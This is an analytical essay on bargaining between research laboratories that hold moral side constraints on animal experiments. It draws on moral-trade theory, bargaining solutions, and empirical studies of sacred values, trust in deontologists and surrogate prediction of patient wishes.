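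One reply is that the benefits may be large enough to justify the harm. Most lives contain a great deal of good, and nobody has shown that the ratio of benefit to harm is lower than deontologists require. The argument would also forbid having children, since a child's descendants will cause harm too, but most deontologists who have considered the question do not think having children is wrong.

Another reply denies that the driver causes these harms in the sense that matters. Suppose a driver cuts off a man who was on his way to rob a bank, so the robbery happens a few minutes later and somewhat differently. In one sense the driver caused that particular robbery, but did not harm its victims, because a robbery would have happened anyway. Similarly, the people on the road would have had children anyway, and those children would have had much the same mixture of good and bad effects. Mogensen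 and MacAskill do not think that other people's free choices are enough to break the chain of responsibility. They accept that it can sound wrong to say someone did a harm that another person freely carried out, but they attribute this to what the statement would suggest in conversation.

They also suggest that deontologists could escape paralysis by devoting themselves to the long-term future, where the benefits might be big enough to outweigh the harms. This looks doubtful on their own assumptions, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes enormous future suffering more likely. If causing harm counts for much more than providing benefits, that risk could make the attempt impermissible.

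A can apply the reply about the robbery to plan 2. If A was going to run the experiments anyway, and B's work only changes when they happen, B might reasonably say that it has not caused them, though it may still object to taking part. If A could not run them without B's chemistry, that claim is much harder to defend.

A partner whose rule covered every indirect contribution would have to refuse plan 3 as well, since A could spend its share of the gains on animal experiments elsewhere. So if B is willing to do business at all, A can assume that B's rule allows some indirect contributions, and it can look at B's past choices to find out which. Suppose B buys chemicals from a supplier that tests on animals and uses published results from animal studies, but left a research consortium when another member opened an animal facility. B then seems willing to trade with people who run such experiments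 but not to be their partner, so A should expect it to refuse plan 2.

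## When a refusal stops a joint project and when it changes it

If B refuses plan 2 as well as plan 1, the laboratories can still develop the drug under plan 3. Ord expects principled refusals to leave plenty of room for agreement in this way. A side constraint rules out trades that would require its holder to break it, but many other trades remain, and none of his examples requires anyone to break a side constraint.

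Some constraints create trades. Ord imagines someone who believes they must not lie, even to prevent suffering, but may persuade somebody else to lie. This person needs a partner, whereas someone without the constraint could tell the lie themselves. If B has an own-acts constraint, it likewise needs A for the part of the work it can't do itself.

A constraint can also reduce how much its holder will offer in a trade. Ord describes a vegetarian who thinks it matters much more that she doesn't eat meat than that other people stop. She would probably offer less than Victoria did to get someone else to change their diet. Ord thinks she would still see some value in the change, because she presumably cares at least somewhat about the animals' suffering.

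### When a constraint blocks the project

B's constraint blocks the project if two conditions hold:

1. Every plan that both laboratories prefer to no deal includes an act that B's rule forbids.
2. Nobody else can do that act permissibly, meaning without breaking a rule of their own and without putting B in breach for taking part.

If B has a participation constraint, the second condition always holds. If B has an own-acts constraint, the condition fails whenever A or a contractor is willing and able to do the work.

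In the original table, the first condition fails because plan 3 uses no animals and benefits both laboratories. Suppose instead that extra safety studies left A 1 unit worse off overall under plan 3, while B still gained 6. A's participation constraint would then block the project unless B compensated A. If B paid A 3 units, A would gain 2 and B would gain 3. When the laboratories can pay each other, plan 3 can benefit both unless their combined gain is zero or less.

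Ord suggests two other ways to save a deal. He imagines two people who could achieve more by working together, but who each slightly prefer working alone to joining the other's project. They can take turns if the situation comes up every week, or toss a coin if it comes up only once. Suppose project X is worth 10 to A and −2 to B, and project Y is the reverse. The coin toss is worth 4 to each of them on average.

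The coin toss doesn't help if B has an absolute constraint against something it would have to do in project X, because B would be accepting a 50 per cent chance of having to do it. The two could still choose project Y, with B paying A 5 units, so that A gains 3 and B gains 5. A payment can make a plan acceptable to a side that would otherwise be worse off, as long as B's constraint allows the plan.

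### Which plan to offer first

Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B has an own-acts constraint, a 10 per cent chance that it has a participation constraint and a 60 per cent chance that it has neither. If a refusal would end the talks, A's three possible offers compare as follows:

| Offer | Chance that B accepts | Average gain to A |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 60% | 6.0 |
| Plan 2 | 90% | 8.1 |
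| Plan 3 | 100% | 7.0 |

A should offer plan 2. If the probability of a participation constraint is *q*, plan 2 is worth 9(1 − *q*) to A, so plan 3 becomes the better offer once *q* exceeds 2/9 (about 22 per cent). The probability of an own-acts constraint doesn't affect this comparison. If A had treated the two constraints as a single 40 per cent chance that B objects to animal experiments, it would have chosen plan 3 and lost 1.1 units on average.

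Now suppose the talks continue after a refusal, but each refusal costs A an amount *c* in delay and goodwill. If A offers plans 1, 2 and 3 in turn, its average gain is

0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (9 − *c*) + 0.1 × (7 − 2*c*) = 9.4 − 0.5*c*.

If A starts with plan 2 and falls back on plan 3, its average gain is

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (7 − *c*) = 8.8 − 0.1*c*.

A should therefore start with plan 1 if a refusal loses A less than 1.5 units, and with plan 2 if it loses more. If a refusal instead loses A nothing but might make B leave the project, A should start with plan 2 once that risk is above about 18 per cent per refusal.

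A should also update its estimates during the talks. If B rejects plan 1, the probability of a participation constraint rises from 10 per cent to 0.1/0.4, or 25 per cent, which is above the limit of 22 per cent. So if A expects that it can make only one more offer, it should skip plan 2 and propose plan 3, even though plan 2 would have been the best single offer at the start.

If B answers honestly beforehand, A can choose the right plan immediately. A then gets 9.4 units on average, minus whatever it loses by asking. Asking gains A up to 1.3 units compared with making a single offer, but only up to 0.5 units if the talks can continue after a refusal and a refusal loses A 1 unit.

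A can get nearly the same result by offering all three plans at once and adding 0.1 units to B's share of plan 1. An unconstrained B will choose plan 1, a B with an own-acts constraint will choose plan 2, and a B with a participation constraint will choose plan 3. A's average gain is then 9.34.

### How a constraint changes the split

A constraint can affect how the partners divide their gains as well as which plan they choose. Suppose the laboratories have 10 units of patent income to divide and both get nothing if they fail to agree. B's charter forbids it to let a commercial partner take more than 60 per cent of the income from a medicine, so A can receive at most 6 units.

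One of several solutions in bargaining theory, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, is the division with the highest product of the two parties' gains over the no-deal outcome. Without B's rule, that is an equal split, since 5 × 5 = 25 and every other division gives less. The rule removes only divisions that give A more than 6, so the equal split is available and still has the highest product. In general, removing options other than the Nash solution does not change the solution.

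The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have received. Without the rule, each laboratory could receive up to 10 units, so each gets 5. With the rule, A could receive at most 6 and B could still receive 10, so A gets 3.75 and B gets 6.25, which is 62.5 per cent of each maximum. The rule reduces A's share by 1.25 units even though it permits an equal split.

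| Most that A may receive | Nash: A, B | Kalai–Smorodinsky: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no rule) | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 8 | 5, 5 | 4.44, 5.56 |
| 6 | 5, 5 | 3.75, 6.25 |
| 4 | 4, 6 | 2.86, 7.14 |
| 2 | 2, 8 | 1.67, 8.33 |

If an arbitrator used the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, B would gain by inventing any limit on A's share, but under the Nash solution, B would gain only if the limit were below 5 units. A can do the same to B, and if each invents a rule that limits the other to 4 units, they rule out every division of the full 10.

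B has less reason to invent a rule against animal experiments, because the rule would reduce the total the laboratories divide. If they can pay each other, plan 1 gives them 18 units to share, plan 2 gives them 17 and plan 3 gives them 13. Both solutions divide these totals equally, so pretending to have a participation constraint would reduce B's share from 9 to 6.5. A should therefore be more suspicious of a principle that limits A's share than of one that makes both laboratories poorer.

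A sincere participation constraint also leaves A 2.5 units worse off, and A may feel that B should bear the whole loss from its own principles. That would leave A with 9 units and B with 4. Neither solution supports this division, because both depend only on which outcomes are available, not on why others are missing. The laboratories would have to settle whether it is fair some other way.

B might also gain by hiding a constraint. Ord notes that moral trade could encourage people who think animals don't matter to start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. Similarly, B could announce plans for animal experiments it would never run, then accept payment for cancelling them. A should not pay B to follow a rule that B would have followed anyway.

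### Offering money for a principle

These calculations assume that offering B more money will at worst make no difference, but evidence from violent political conflicts suggests that it can make matters worse. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All participants opposed the compromises in these deals. Some also treated the issue as a sacred value, meaning they rejected any compromise on it however much their people would gain. Among the settlers, 46 per cent took this view of giving up land.

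In each experiment, a third of the participants read a basic deal. In one deal for the settlers, Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank as part of a two-state treaty. Another third read the same deal with an added benefit, such as a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The remaining third read a version in which the other side also gave up something sacred to it, such as the Palestinians dropping their claim to a right of return in the settlers' case.

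The added benefits made participants without a sacred value less angry and less supportive of violence against the deal, but made participants with a sacred value angrier and more supportive of violence. A concession from the other side made those with a sacred value less angry and less supportive of violence. Among students with a sacred value, for example, it roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed.

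None of the four earlier models of a constraint predicts this reaction, since in each of them more money either makes no difference or helps. A could allow for the reaction by assuming that a refusal does more harm after an offer of money. If *c* is 1 for an ordinary refusal but 2 after B turns down a payment, A should start with plan 2 rather than plan 1 plus a bonus.

The study has important limits. The deals were hypothetical, and the participants reported feelings and predictions instead of voting on a treaty. Most of the statistical tests were one-tailed, so they could detect effects only in the direction the researchers expected. Atran describes similar reactions among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians in a passage reprinted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), but he worked with Ginges and another of the original researchers, so these are not independent replications.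 *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* summarises field studies with a weaker claim, that support for violence "appears insensitive to material costs and benefits", which would fit an ordinary absolute constraint. Animal experiments are also very different from a war over land, so A should treat a hostile reaction as a risk, not as the likely result.

Even so, A should be careful about testing B with a higher payment. It could offer staff and equipment before cash, or avoid cash altogether. Ord suggests paying by redirecting donations to a charity the other person chooses, and he thinks a currency that buys only moral services might ease people's anxiety about exchanging sacred things for ordinary ones. It might also help if A compromised on one of its own principles. For instance, if A has always refused on principle to share its unpublished data, offering to share it could show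 B that both sides are giving up something important.

How A describes the plan may also affect B's answer. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that putting a price on sacred values provoked outrage and "moral cleansing", in which people reaffirm their own values. But *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with such exchanges when someone presents them as routine or as tragic choices. A could truthfully describe plan 1 as a tragic choice between harming animals and leaving patients without a treatment. If B then agrees, its constraint was probably not absolute. If A merely calls the experiments routine, it gives B no new reason to accept them, and B may change its mind later.

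### Whether B can afford to refuse

A partner may stand on principle only when it has a good alternative to agreement. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009), 212 business students negotiated in pairs. One student represented a logging company and the other a Native American tribe that considered the trees sacred. Before the talks, about half of the students wrote passionately about the principles at stake, and the others wrote about how they would approach the negotiation. If a pair failed to agree, the dispute would go to court. Both students in a pair believed they had either a 25 or a 75 per cent chance of losing there.

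| Chance of losing in court | No agreement after writing about principles | No agreement after writing about approach |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 21% | 4% |
| 75% | 0% | 8% |

Writing about principles led to more failed talks only when both sides had a strong case. (The difference in the bottom row was not statistically significant.) Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that some issues are "pseudo-sacred", meaning people refuse to compromise on them when they are in a strong enough position to refuse, but trade them away when they aren't.

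The students were playing assigned roles, so few of them were risking a principle of their own. The numbers were also small, since 21 per cent was only about five pairs. The agreements in the weak condition don't necessarily show that the tribe would trade away its principle. Its representative believed there was a 75 per cent chance that a court would let the company cut down all four groves, so giving up one or two could save trees. Someone trying to protect as many sacred trees as possible would accept that deal, but someone with an absolute constraint against consenting to any felling would refuse it.

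A should therefore find out what B's alternatives are before predicting its answer. Suppose B has a threshold of 20 units, so it would normally refuse plan 1 even if the only alternative were no deal. If B is close to bankruptcy and would lose 15 without a deal, plan 1 is worth 23 more than no deal. That exceeds the threshold, so B accepts, but only because it is desperate. If plan 3 is possible, A can keep B solvent without asking it to break its rule.

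### Whether people accept moral trades

In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, an early draft from 2025, Pelc developed a formal model of moral trade and tested people's willingness to take part. In the model, a Democrat and a Republican each plan to give $100 to their own party, but could agree to give it to park conservation instead. Each values a dollar for their own party at γ, a dollar for the other party at −γ and a dollar for parks at α.

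| What the two people do | Payoff to the first | Payoff to the second |
|---|---|---|
| Both give to their parties | 0 | 0 |
| Both give to parks | 200α | 200α |
| First gives to parks, second to a party | 100α − 100γ | 100α + 100γ |

If both keep the agreement, both are better off than without it, however partisan they are. But if γ is greater than α, each does better by secretly breaking it, whatever the other does. Each also has an incentive to exaggerate how much they care about their party, to make their sacrifice look larger.

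Pelc expected stronger partisans to be less willing to trade. Under these payoffs, this could be because they lose more if the other person cheats. They don't gain less from a deal that both sides keep, since that gain, 200α, does not depend on γ. Someone who intends to keep the deal should agree only if the chance that the other person will keep it is above (γ − α)/(γ + α), which is 50 per cent if γ is three times α and 80 per cent if it is nine times α.

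In a survey of 2,244 Americans, 86 per cent said they would accept such a deal about party donations, with the money going to a charity they liked. For donations to groups on either side of the abortion debate, 73 per cent said they would accept. In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, Pelc put a similar offer to 2,139 Democrats and Republicans, and 83 per cent accepted, including 78 per cent of strong partisans and 88 per cent of moderate ones. Whether the other person was a strong partisan made almost no difference.

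The first survey also asked for people's main concern about the deal:

| Main concern | Party donations | Abortion donations |
|---|---|---|
| The other person might not keep the deal | 27% | 23% |
| My side's organisations are more effective | 12% | 14% |
| People should not make deals about their beliefs | 14% | 17% |
| I would be betraying my beliefs | 4% | 12% |
| None of these | 43% | 34% |

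The fear of being cheated was more common than the two principled objections combined for party donations, but less common for abortion (23 against 29 per cent). A partner that hesitates over a moral trade may therefore have no constraint against it and simply want better guarantees.

Most respondents leaned towards deontology on a short test of moral reasoning, yet large majorities accepted. The draft's introduction describes consequentialists as significantly more open to moral trade, but the evidence for this is weak, because the difference reached only the 10 per cent significance level in the first study and there was no sign of it in the second. These results support Ord's claim that people with side constraints can still trade. But no real money was involved, and withholding a donation is much easier than taking part in an act one considers wrong.

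Pelc also tried to make moral trade seem normal by telling some respondents that members of Congress trade votes. This made them less willing to accept, but only if they leaned towards deontology. So A probably shouldn't try to win B over by pointing out that other laboratories compromise all the time. A also can't count on one successful deal to soften B's attitude. *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, an abstract of the same research, suggests that moral trade may make opponents more tolerant, but in the draft this effect was not statistically significant.

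### Projects with more than two members

When a project has several members, their constraints can jointly block it even if no member's constraints would block it alone. Suppose A and B need a hospital, C, to test the drug on patients, and C has a rule against giving patients a drug that hasn't been tested on animals. If B has a participation constraint, B rules out plans 1 and 2, and C rules out plan 3. A could ask each partner separately and learn that each would accept at least one plan, even though no plan is acceptable to both. If B has only an own-acts constraint, all three can agree on plan 2.

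The risk that refusals will stop a project also depends on whether it needs every member. Suppose each possible member has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. If a project needs five particular members, the chance that all accept is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With ten, it is 35 per cent. But if A can choose any five from seven suitable candidates, the project fails only if three or more refuse, so its chance of going ahead rises to 97 per cent.

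These figures change if members tend to refuse together. Five copies of the same AI model, for example, would probably give the same answer to the same request. If they always did, a project that needed all five would have a 90 per cent chance of going ahead instead of 59 per cent. Adding two more copies as reserves would not help, because they would refuse whenever the first five did. A would do better to choose reserves from a different developer, or people from a different profession, as long as they don't share the constraint.

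If members are easy to replace, a refusal may change who does the work without changing what happens to the animals. If ten laboratories could run A's experiments and A needs only one, the experiments will still go ahead if nine refuse and one agrees. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman describe two forces that can erode moral behaviour in markets. One is the "replacement logic", by which people justify an immoral trade by saying that others would make it if they didn't. The other is market selection, where the least moral trader determines how much trade takes place. They point out that earlier experiments removed both forces by letting each trader exchange at most one unit.

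A member who is hard to replace has more power to change the project and more to gain by inventing a constraint. If replacing B would reduce A's gain by 2 units, B could extract at most about 2 units from A by inventing a constraint. If nobody could replace B, A might give up almost its entire gain to keep the project going. If a project needs five such members and each demands a third of the total gain, the project will fail even though none of them has a real objection to it.

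## How constraints can make a partner easier to work with

B's constraints can also help A. In many joint projects, one side will at some point be able to gain by cheating the other, and a rule against lying or breaking promises can keep B from doing so.

Suppose that under plan 3, A has to hand over its unpublished data before B starts work. If B keeps the agreement, A gains 7 and B gains 6, as before. If B takes the data and finishes the drug with another partner, B gains 9 and A loses 10, and A could never prove what happened. A should sign only if the chance that B will keep its word is above 10/17, or about 59 per cent. If A knows that B has an absolute constraint against breaking promises, A can sign without worrying that B will take the data, and B gains the 6 units it would have missed if A had refused.

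### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Ord thinks a rigid rule against lying and promise-breaking could make moral trade much easier, because other people can see that someone who holds it is telling the truth and will keep their agreements. Consequentialists may have more trouble, because under most forms of consequentialism they should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and breaking it would not damage their reputation.

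A partner need not be selfish to decide to break an agreement. In the earlier deal, a Democrat and a Republican agreed to fund parks instead of their parties. A donor who cared more about their party than about parks could do more good, by their own standards, by secretly breaking the agreement. A consequentialist laboratory might keep its agreement with A because cheating would lower the laboratories' combined gain from 13 to −1, but only if it cares about A's losses and has no better use for the 9 units.

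Ord distinguishes two kinds of trust that each side needs in the other. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised, and counterfactual trust is confidence that it would not have done the same thing without the deal. Receipts, repeated dealings and money in escrow can support factual trust, but contract law seems unable to support counterfactual trust. If A pays B to cancel some animal experiments, no court can establish whether B would have run them. A may have little evidence except B's word, which is more credible if B has a rule against lying. Even an honest B could be wrong, since people don't always know what they would have done.

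B's honesty also makes its other constraints less costly to A. In the earlier example with three possible offers, asking B what it would refuse gained A up to 1.3 units, but only if B answered truthfully. (A rule against lying may still allow B to say nothing.)

### The two surgeons

If constraints make people easier to trust, consequentialists might have a reason to acquire some. The essay *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* argues for this by comparing two equally good surgeons in a city short of organs for transplant. Andrew would never murder a patient for their organs because he finds murder abhorrent. Bob would never do it either, but his reason is that someone might find out, which would be bad for him and for the reputation of consequentialism.

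Most people would probably feel safer as patients of Andrew, who has a constraint against murder, than of Bob, who is a consequentialist. Bob might kill a patient if he underestimated the risk of discovery or correctly saw that there was none. He wants patients and could do good with the money they pay him, so he would probably do better to adopt Andrew's constraint. He could remain a consequentialist about everything else.

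The argument assumes that other people can partly see Bob's motives. One commenter asked why Bob shouldn't pretend to be like Andrew. Another replied that people talk openly about their moral views and read each other well enough to get at least weak evidence of who is trustworthy.

We can use the laboratories to work out how good the evidence has to be. Suppose half of A's possible partners have a constraint against breaking promises and the other half would take the data. A's impression of each partner is correct with probability *s*, and A deals only with partners who seem reliable. A fraction *s* of those partners will keep their word, so A gains on average if *s* is above 59 per cent. A partner with the constraint gets a deal with probability *s* and earns 6*s* on average, while a partner without it earns 9(1 − *s*). Partners with the constraint therefore earn more if *s* is above 60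 per cent. At 70 per cent, they earn 4.2 and partners without it earn 2.7.

This advantage can disappear if the constraint becomes common enough. If A's impressions are 70 per cent accurate and more than 77 per cent of partners keep their promises, A does best by dealing even with partners who seem unreliable. A partner without the constraint then gets 9 from every deal, while a partner with it gets 6.

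The essay adds that the change has to be more or less irrevocable. If Bob could drop his constraint whenever he had a strong enough reason, patients could trust him little more than before. Commenters complained that the essay barely explains how to make such a change or prove it to others. One suggested that getting angry about a lie, instead of calmly disapproving, might be weak evidence of a real aversion to lying. Another replied that consequentialists could be just as upset by the harm a lie does. The essay leaves open which AI systems its argument applies to. An AI partner's constraint may be less permanent than a person's if the developer can retrain the AI.

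### Whom people trust

*Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (Everett, Pizarro and Crockett, 2016) tested whether people prefer partners who reject killing one person to save several. American volunteers read another person's answer to a dilemma such as the footbridge case, and the reason for it. They then played a trust game with that person. The volunteer received a small sum, such as 30 cents, and could send any part of it to the partner. The researchers multiplied whatever the volunteer sent, and the partner could return any part of the total.

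| Dilemma | Share sent to a partner who rejects the killing | Share sent to a partner who accepts it | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, hypothetical money | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Footbridge, real money | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
| Trapdoor | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Switch | 53% | 59% | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Wounded soldier | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

The effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations. The real-money result came from only 144 people, and when Everett and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger sample, the effect size fell to 0.31.

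In the trapdoor case, the man in the story drops the stranger onto the track by flipping a switch instead of pushing him. Volunteers still preferred the partner who rejected the killing, so they were not reacting only to the physical violence. They had no clear preference in the switch case, where the one death is a side effect. In the last case, a wounded soldier is stuck in a trap and begs his leader not to leave him for the enemy to torture. Volunteers sent more to a partner who thought the leader should kill the soldier.

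A follow-up experiment specified whether the soldier wanted to die. Volunteers sent more to partners who would do what he asked, whether that meant killing him or leaving him alive. Everett and colleagues conclude that people value respect for others' wishes more than strict obedience to a rule against killing. If so, a rule against using A's data without permission might reassure A, but B's rigid rules will not necessarily do so.

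*The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by some of the same researchers, separated two parts of consequentialism. These are willingness to harm some people to help others, and impartial beneficence, which means treating everyone's well-being as equally important. In four studies with 2,086 participants, the researchers found that participants entrusted more money to people who rejected harming some to help others. Participants also preferred people who rejected impartial beneficence as friends or spouses, but not as political leaders. A research partner's role differs from all of these, so it is hard to say which result applies to the laboratories.

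The first set of findings has held up only in part. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a successful replication from 2017. But *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) reported a different result with a new dilemma, in which a doctor can save a hospital room full of patients from leaking gas by letting it flow into a room with one soldier. The analysis covered 930 people, who each played eight trust games with partners whose answers to the dilemma they knew.

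Participants mostly trusted partners who agreed with them. Those who accepted the sacrifice gave about 2.7 more credits out of 10 to partners who also accepted it, while those who rejected it gave about 1.5 more to partners who also rejected it. Most participants accepted the sacrifice, so partners who accepted it received more trust overall. Changing the details of the story, such as how many patients were at risk, made much less difference.

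Bostyn and colleagues used only one basic dilemma in their main study, but found the same pattern when they reanalysed a pilot study that included the footbridge dilemma. In 2016, Everett and colleagues had found instead that participants who accepted pushing the man usually had no preference between the two partners. If Bostyn and colleagues are right, B's constraint will make B seem more trustworthy mainly to partners who share it, and Bob might even lose some patients by becoming more like Andrew.

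### Whether the trust is deserved

These experiments measured how trustworthy people seem, not how they behave. In Molly Crockett's Edge talk, *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asks whether people like deontology or trustworthiness, since the two don't seem to be the same. Crockett replies that we can't see inside other people's heads, so we infer how far we can trust them from their moral judgements.

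People can be wrong to trust a partner more because of its moral constraints. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a game in which one player could send 20 cents to another, who would receive 60 cents and decide how much to send back. Players trusted partners more if they had rejected the killing in the dilemma. Average transfers were 69.2 per cent to these partners and 57.7 per cent to the others, according to a *Correction* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2019). But the partners who had rejected the killing were not more trustworthy, or more generous when they could simply give money to a stranger.

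A therefore shouldn't treat B's objection to animal experiments as evidence that B will keep a contract. B's attitude to lying is probably more informative. Capraro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who refused to tell a lie that would benefit everyone involved were also more altruistic and cooperative in economic games. B's record of keeping promises against its own interest would be better evidence still, because B could claim to hold a principle that it doesn't.

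### Traders with a Kantian concern

Moral concerns can also help partners reach an agreement. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) models a sale in which the seller names a price and the buyer simultaneously names the most they will pay. They trade at the seller's price if the buyer's limit is at least as high. Each trader chooses both a selling price and a buying limit before learning which role they will have.

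Suppose the item costs the seller 4 to supply and is worth 10 to the buyer, so a sale creates 6 units of gain. Two self-interested traders can still fail to trade. If each would ask 11 as a seller and pay at most 3 as a buyer, neither can do better by changing only their own numbers, because the seller would lose 1 by selling at 3 and the buyer would lose 1 by paying 11.

Rivero-Wildemauwe then adds a concern based on Kant's idea that we should act only on principles we could want everyone to follow. Each trader maximises

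(1 − κ) × (own expected gain) + κ × (own expected gain if the other trader used the same strategy),

where κ is between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the concern. A trader who asks 11 but would pay only 3 would never trade with a copy of themselves. If they change both numbers to 7, their actual gain is still zero, because the other trader hasn't moved. But they would trade with a copy, which is worth 3 units on average because they have an even chance of being the buyer or the seller. The second term therefore rises from 0 to 3κ, so the trader makes the change.

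For any κ strictly between 0 and 1, an outcome is stable only if the traders always trade, and at the same price whoever sells. If even one trader has this concern, a failure to trade cannot be stable. Altruism is less effective. In this example, a failure to trade can remain stable unless the traders value each other's gains at more than 40 per cent of their own.

Two fully Kantian traders, with κ = 1, can do worse than two partly Kantian ones. Each is satisfied with any price that they would accept themselves. Suppose the first would ask 5 and pay up to 6, and the second would ask 8 and pay up to 9. The second will buy from the first, but the first will not buy from the second. Trade is always possible in at least one direction, because the trader with the higher limit will accept the other's price. But whether they actually trade may depend on who is selling, since neither takes account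 of what the other is doing.

A stronger Kantian concern helps if sellers can hide defects. Suppose good items cost 6 and are worth 10, while bad items cost 3 and are worth 2, and the buyer can't tell them apart. Self-interested traders never reach a stable outcome in which only good items change hands. With the Kantian concern, such an outcome exists if the concern's strength, κ, is at least 0.75 and at least 43 per cent of items are good.

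The model supports only part of the case for rule-bound partners, because its traders can't break an agreement and, except when κ = 1, they weigh their moral concern against their own gains instead of treating it as a constraint. But it suggests that A should prefer a partner who combines principles with some attention to what A is doing.

### When the rule gets in the way

A partner who never makes exceptions will sometimes refuse one that would benefit everyone. Capraro and colleagues compare a world in which nobody lies with one in which people lie only when it is good for both themselves and society. People are better off in the second world by definition, but Capraro and colleagues also give the usual reply that people often can't work out all the consequences of a lie, so a simple rule may serve them better in practice.

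For example, the laboratories might want to test their safety procedures with a false alarm, and all the staff might be glad afterwards that they did. If B has an absolute constraint against lying, it can't announce the alarm, but A can if the constraint covers only B's own acts.

A rule against breaking promises usually causes less trouble, because the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. If new results make the original plan pointless, A can release B and they can agree on something better. The loss is greater if B made the promise to somebody who won't release B or can't be reached.

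B's rules can also conflict. Suppose B promises to work out how to manufacture the drug, then discovers that A is testing it on animals. If B has a participation constraint, staying breaks that constraint and leaving breaks the promise. B may decide to leave, perhaps just when A needs it most, whereas a partner without the constraint would have finished the job. A can avoid this by telling B about the animal testing before B promises anything.

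## Estimating what absent parties want

Partners who keep every promise to each other can still make an agreement that harms someone else. Plans 1 and 2 harm the animals, but the laboratories' figures leave out that harm, and neither laboratory loses anything by underestimating it.

Suppose the experiments do 9 units of harm to the animals, on the same scale as the laboratories' gains. Plan 1 is then worth 10 + 8 − 9 = 9, against 13 for plan 3. But A gains 3 more units from plan 1 than from plan 3, and B gains 2 more. Both benefit if they settle on an estimate of 4 units, which makes plan 1 look better by 14 to 13. If A exaggerated its own costs, B would have a reason to check the figures, because B would end up paying. Nobody in the talks has a similar reason to question a low estimate of the animals' losses. Both laboratories may be sincere, since each could simply be most convinced by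 the study reporting the least pain. Their agreement on a figure is hardly any evidence that it is right.

At the end of his essay, Ord accepts that a moral trade only has to be better according to the people who make it, and could be worse according to everyone else. He thinks such harms are very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all moral views trade enough, partly because many trades will also please outsiders. This is less reassuring for outsiders who can't trade, such as laboratory animals and future people, because they depend on some trader caring about them. An animal charity could pay the laboratories to switch from plan 1 to plan 3, but it would have to offer at least 5 units. Whether it does depends on its budget and whether it hears about the project, as well as how much the animals suffer.

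### Asking a proxy

Hospitals face a similar problem when a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions. Most American states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who should make the decision the patient would have made. This standard is called substituted judgment.

Researchers test surrogates by asking people what treatment they would want in imagined scenarios, then asking their surrogates to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin appointed by law, and several studies found that doctors were less accurate than either.

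Surrogates were also less accurate when the scenario was further from the patient's present life. According to *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, the same review found 79 per cent accuracy for decisions about the patient's current health but only 58 per cent for decisions about dementia. Talking with surrogates about the patient's wishes beforehand did not reliably make them more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. But a 1994 study listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* linked earlier discussions to a 29 per cent increase in accuracy.

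High accuracy can also be misleading. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates on imagined strokes. In one scenario, surrogates correctly predicted 96 per cent of patients' choices about a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always predicting "yes" would have been right 97.5 per cent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. To avoid wronging an absent party, A most needs to find the people who would say no, and a predictor can have high overall accuracy without finding any of them.

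A simple rule can predict a patient's wishes as accurately as a surrogate can. Shalowitz and colleagues used a rule which predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of the cases they could compare, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent. However, many scenarios gave no probabilities, so the researchers had to classify them by whether the outlook sounded good or bad.

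More recent predictors use machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes three models built with survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The models were up to 70.6 per cent accurate at predicting whether someone would want resuscitation, and all three predicted this better than the person's partner did.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a more personal tool, a language model trained further on text by or about the patient. They have not yet fully built or tested it. They accept that nobody could fully check its predictions, because the patient may die without regaining the ability to decide, and a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness. The best available test is to compare predictions with the answers of people who can still speak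 for themselves.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if a patient's messages reveal what they wanted, their family and doctors should read the messages. If the messages don't, the model will rely on patterns in other people's writing while sounding like the patient. She proposes a search tool that shows the relevant statements word for word, with their dates and context. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which a model given interview data predicted people's attitudes well, but Marchegiani replies that this model had the interview text as input when it made its predictions, which a tool trained on years of messages would not have.

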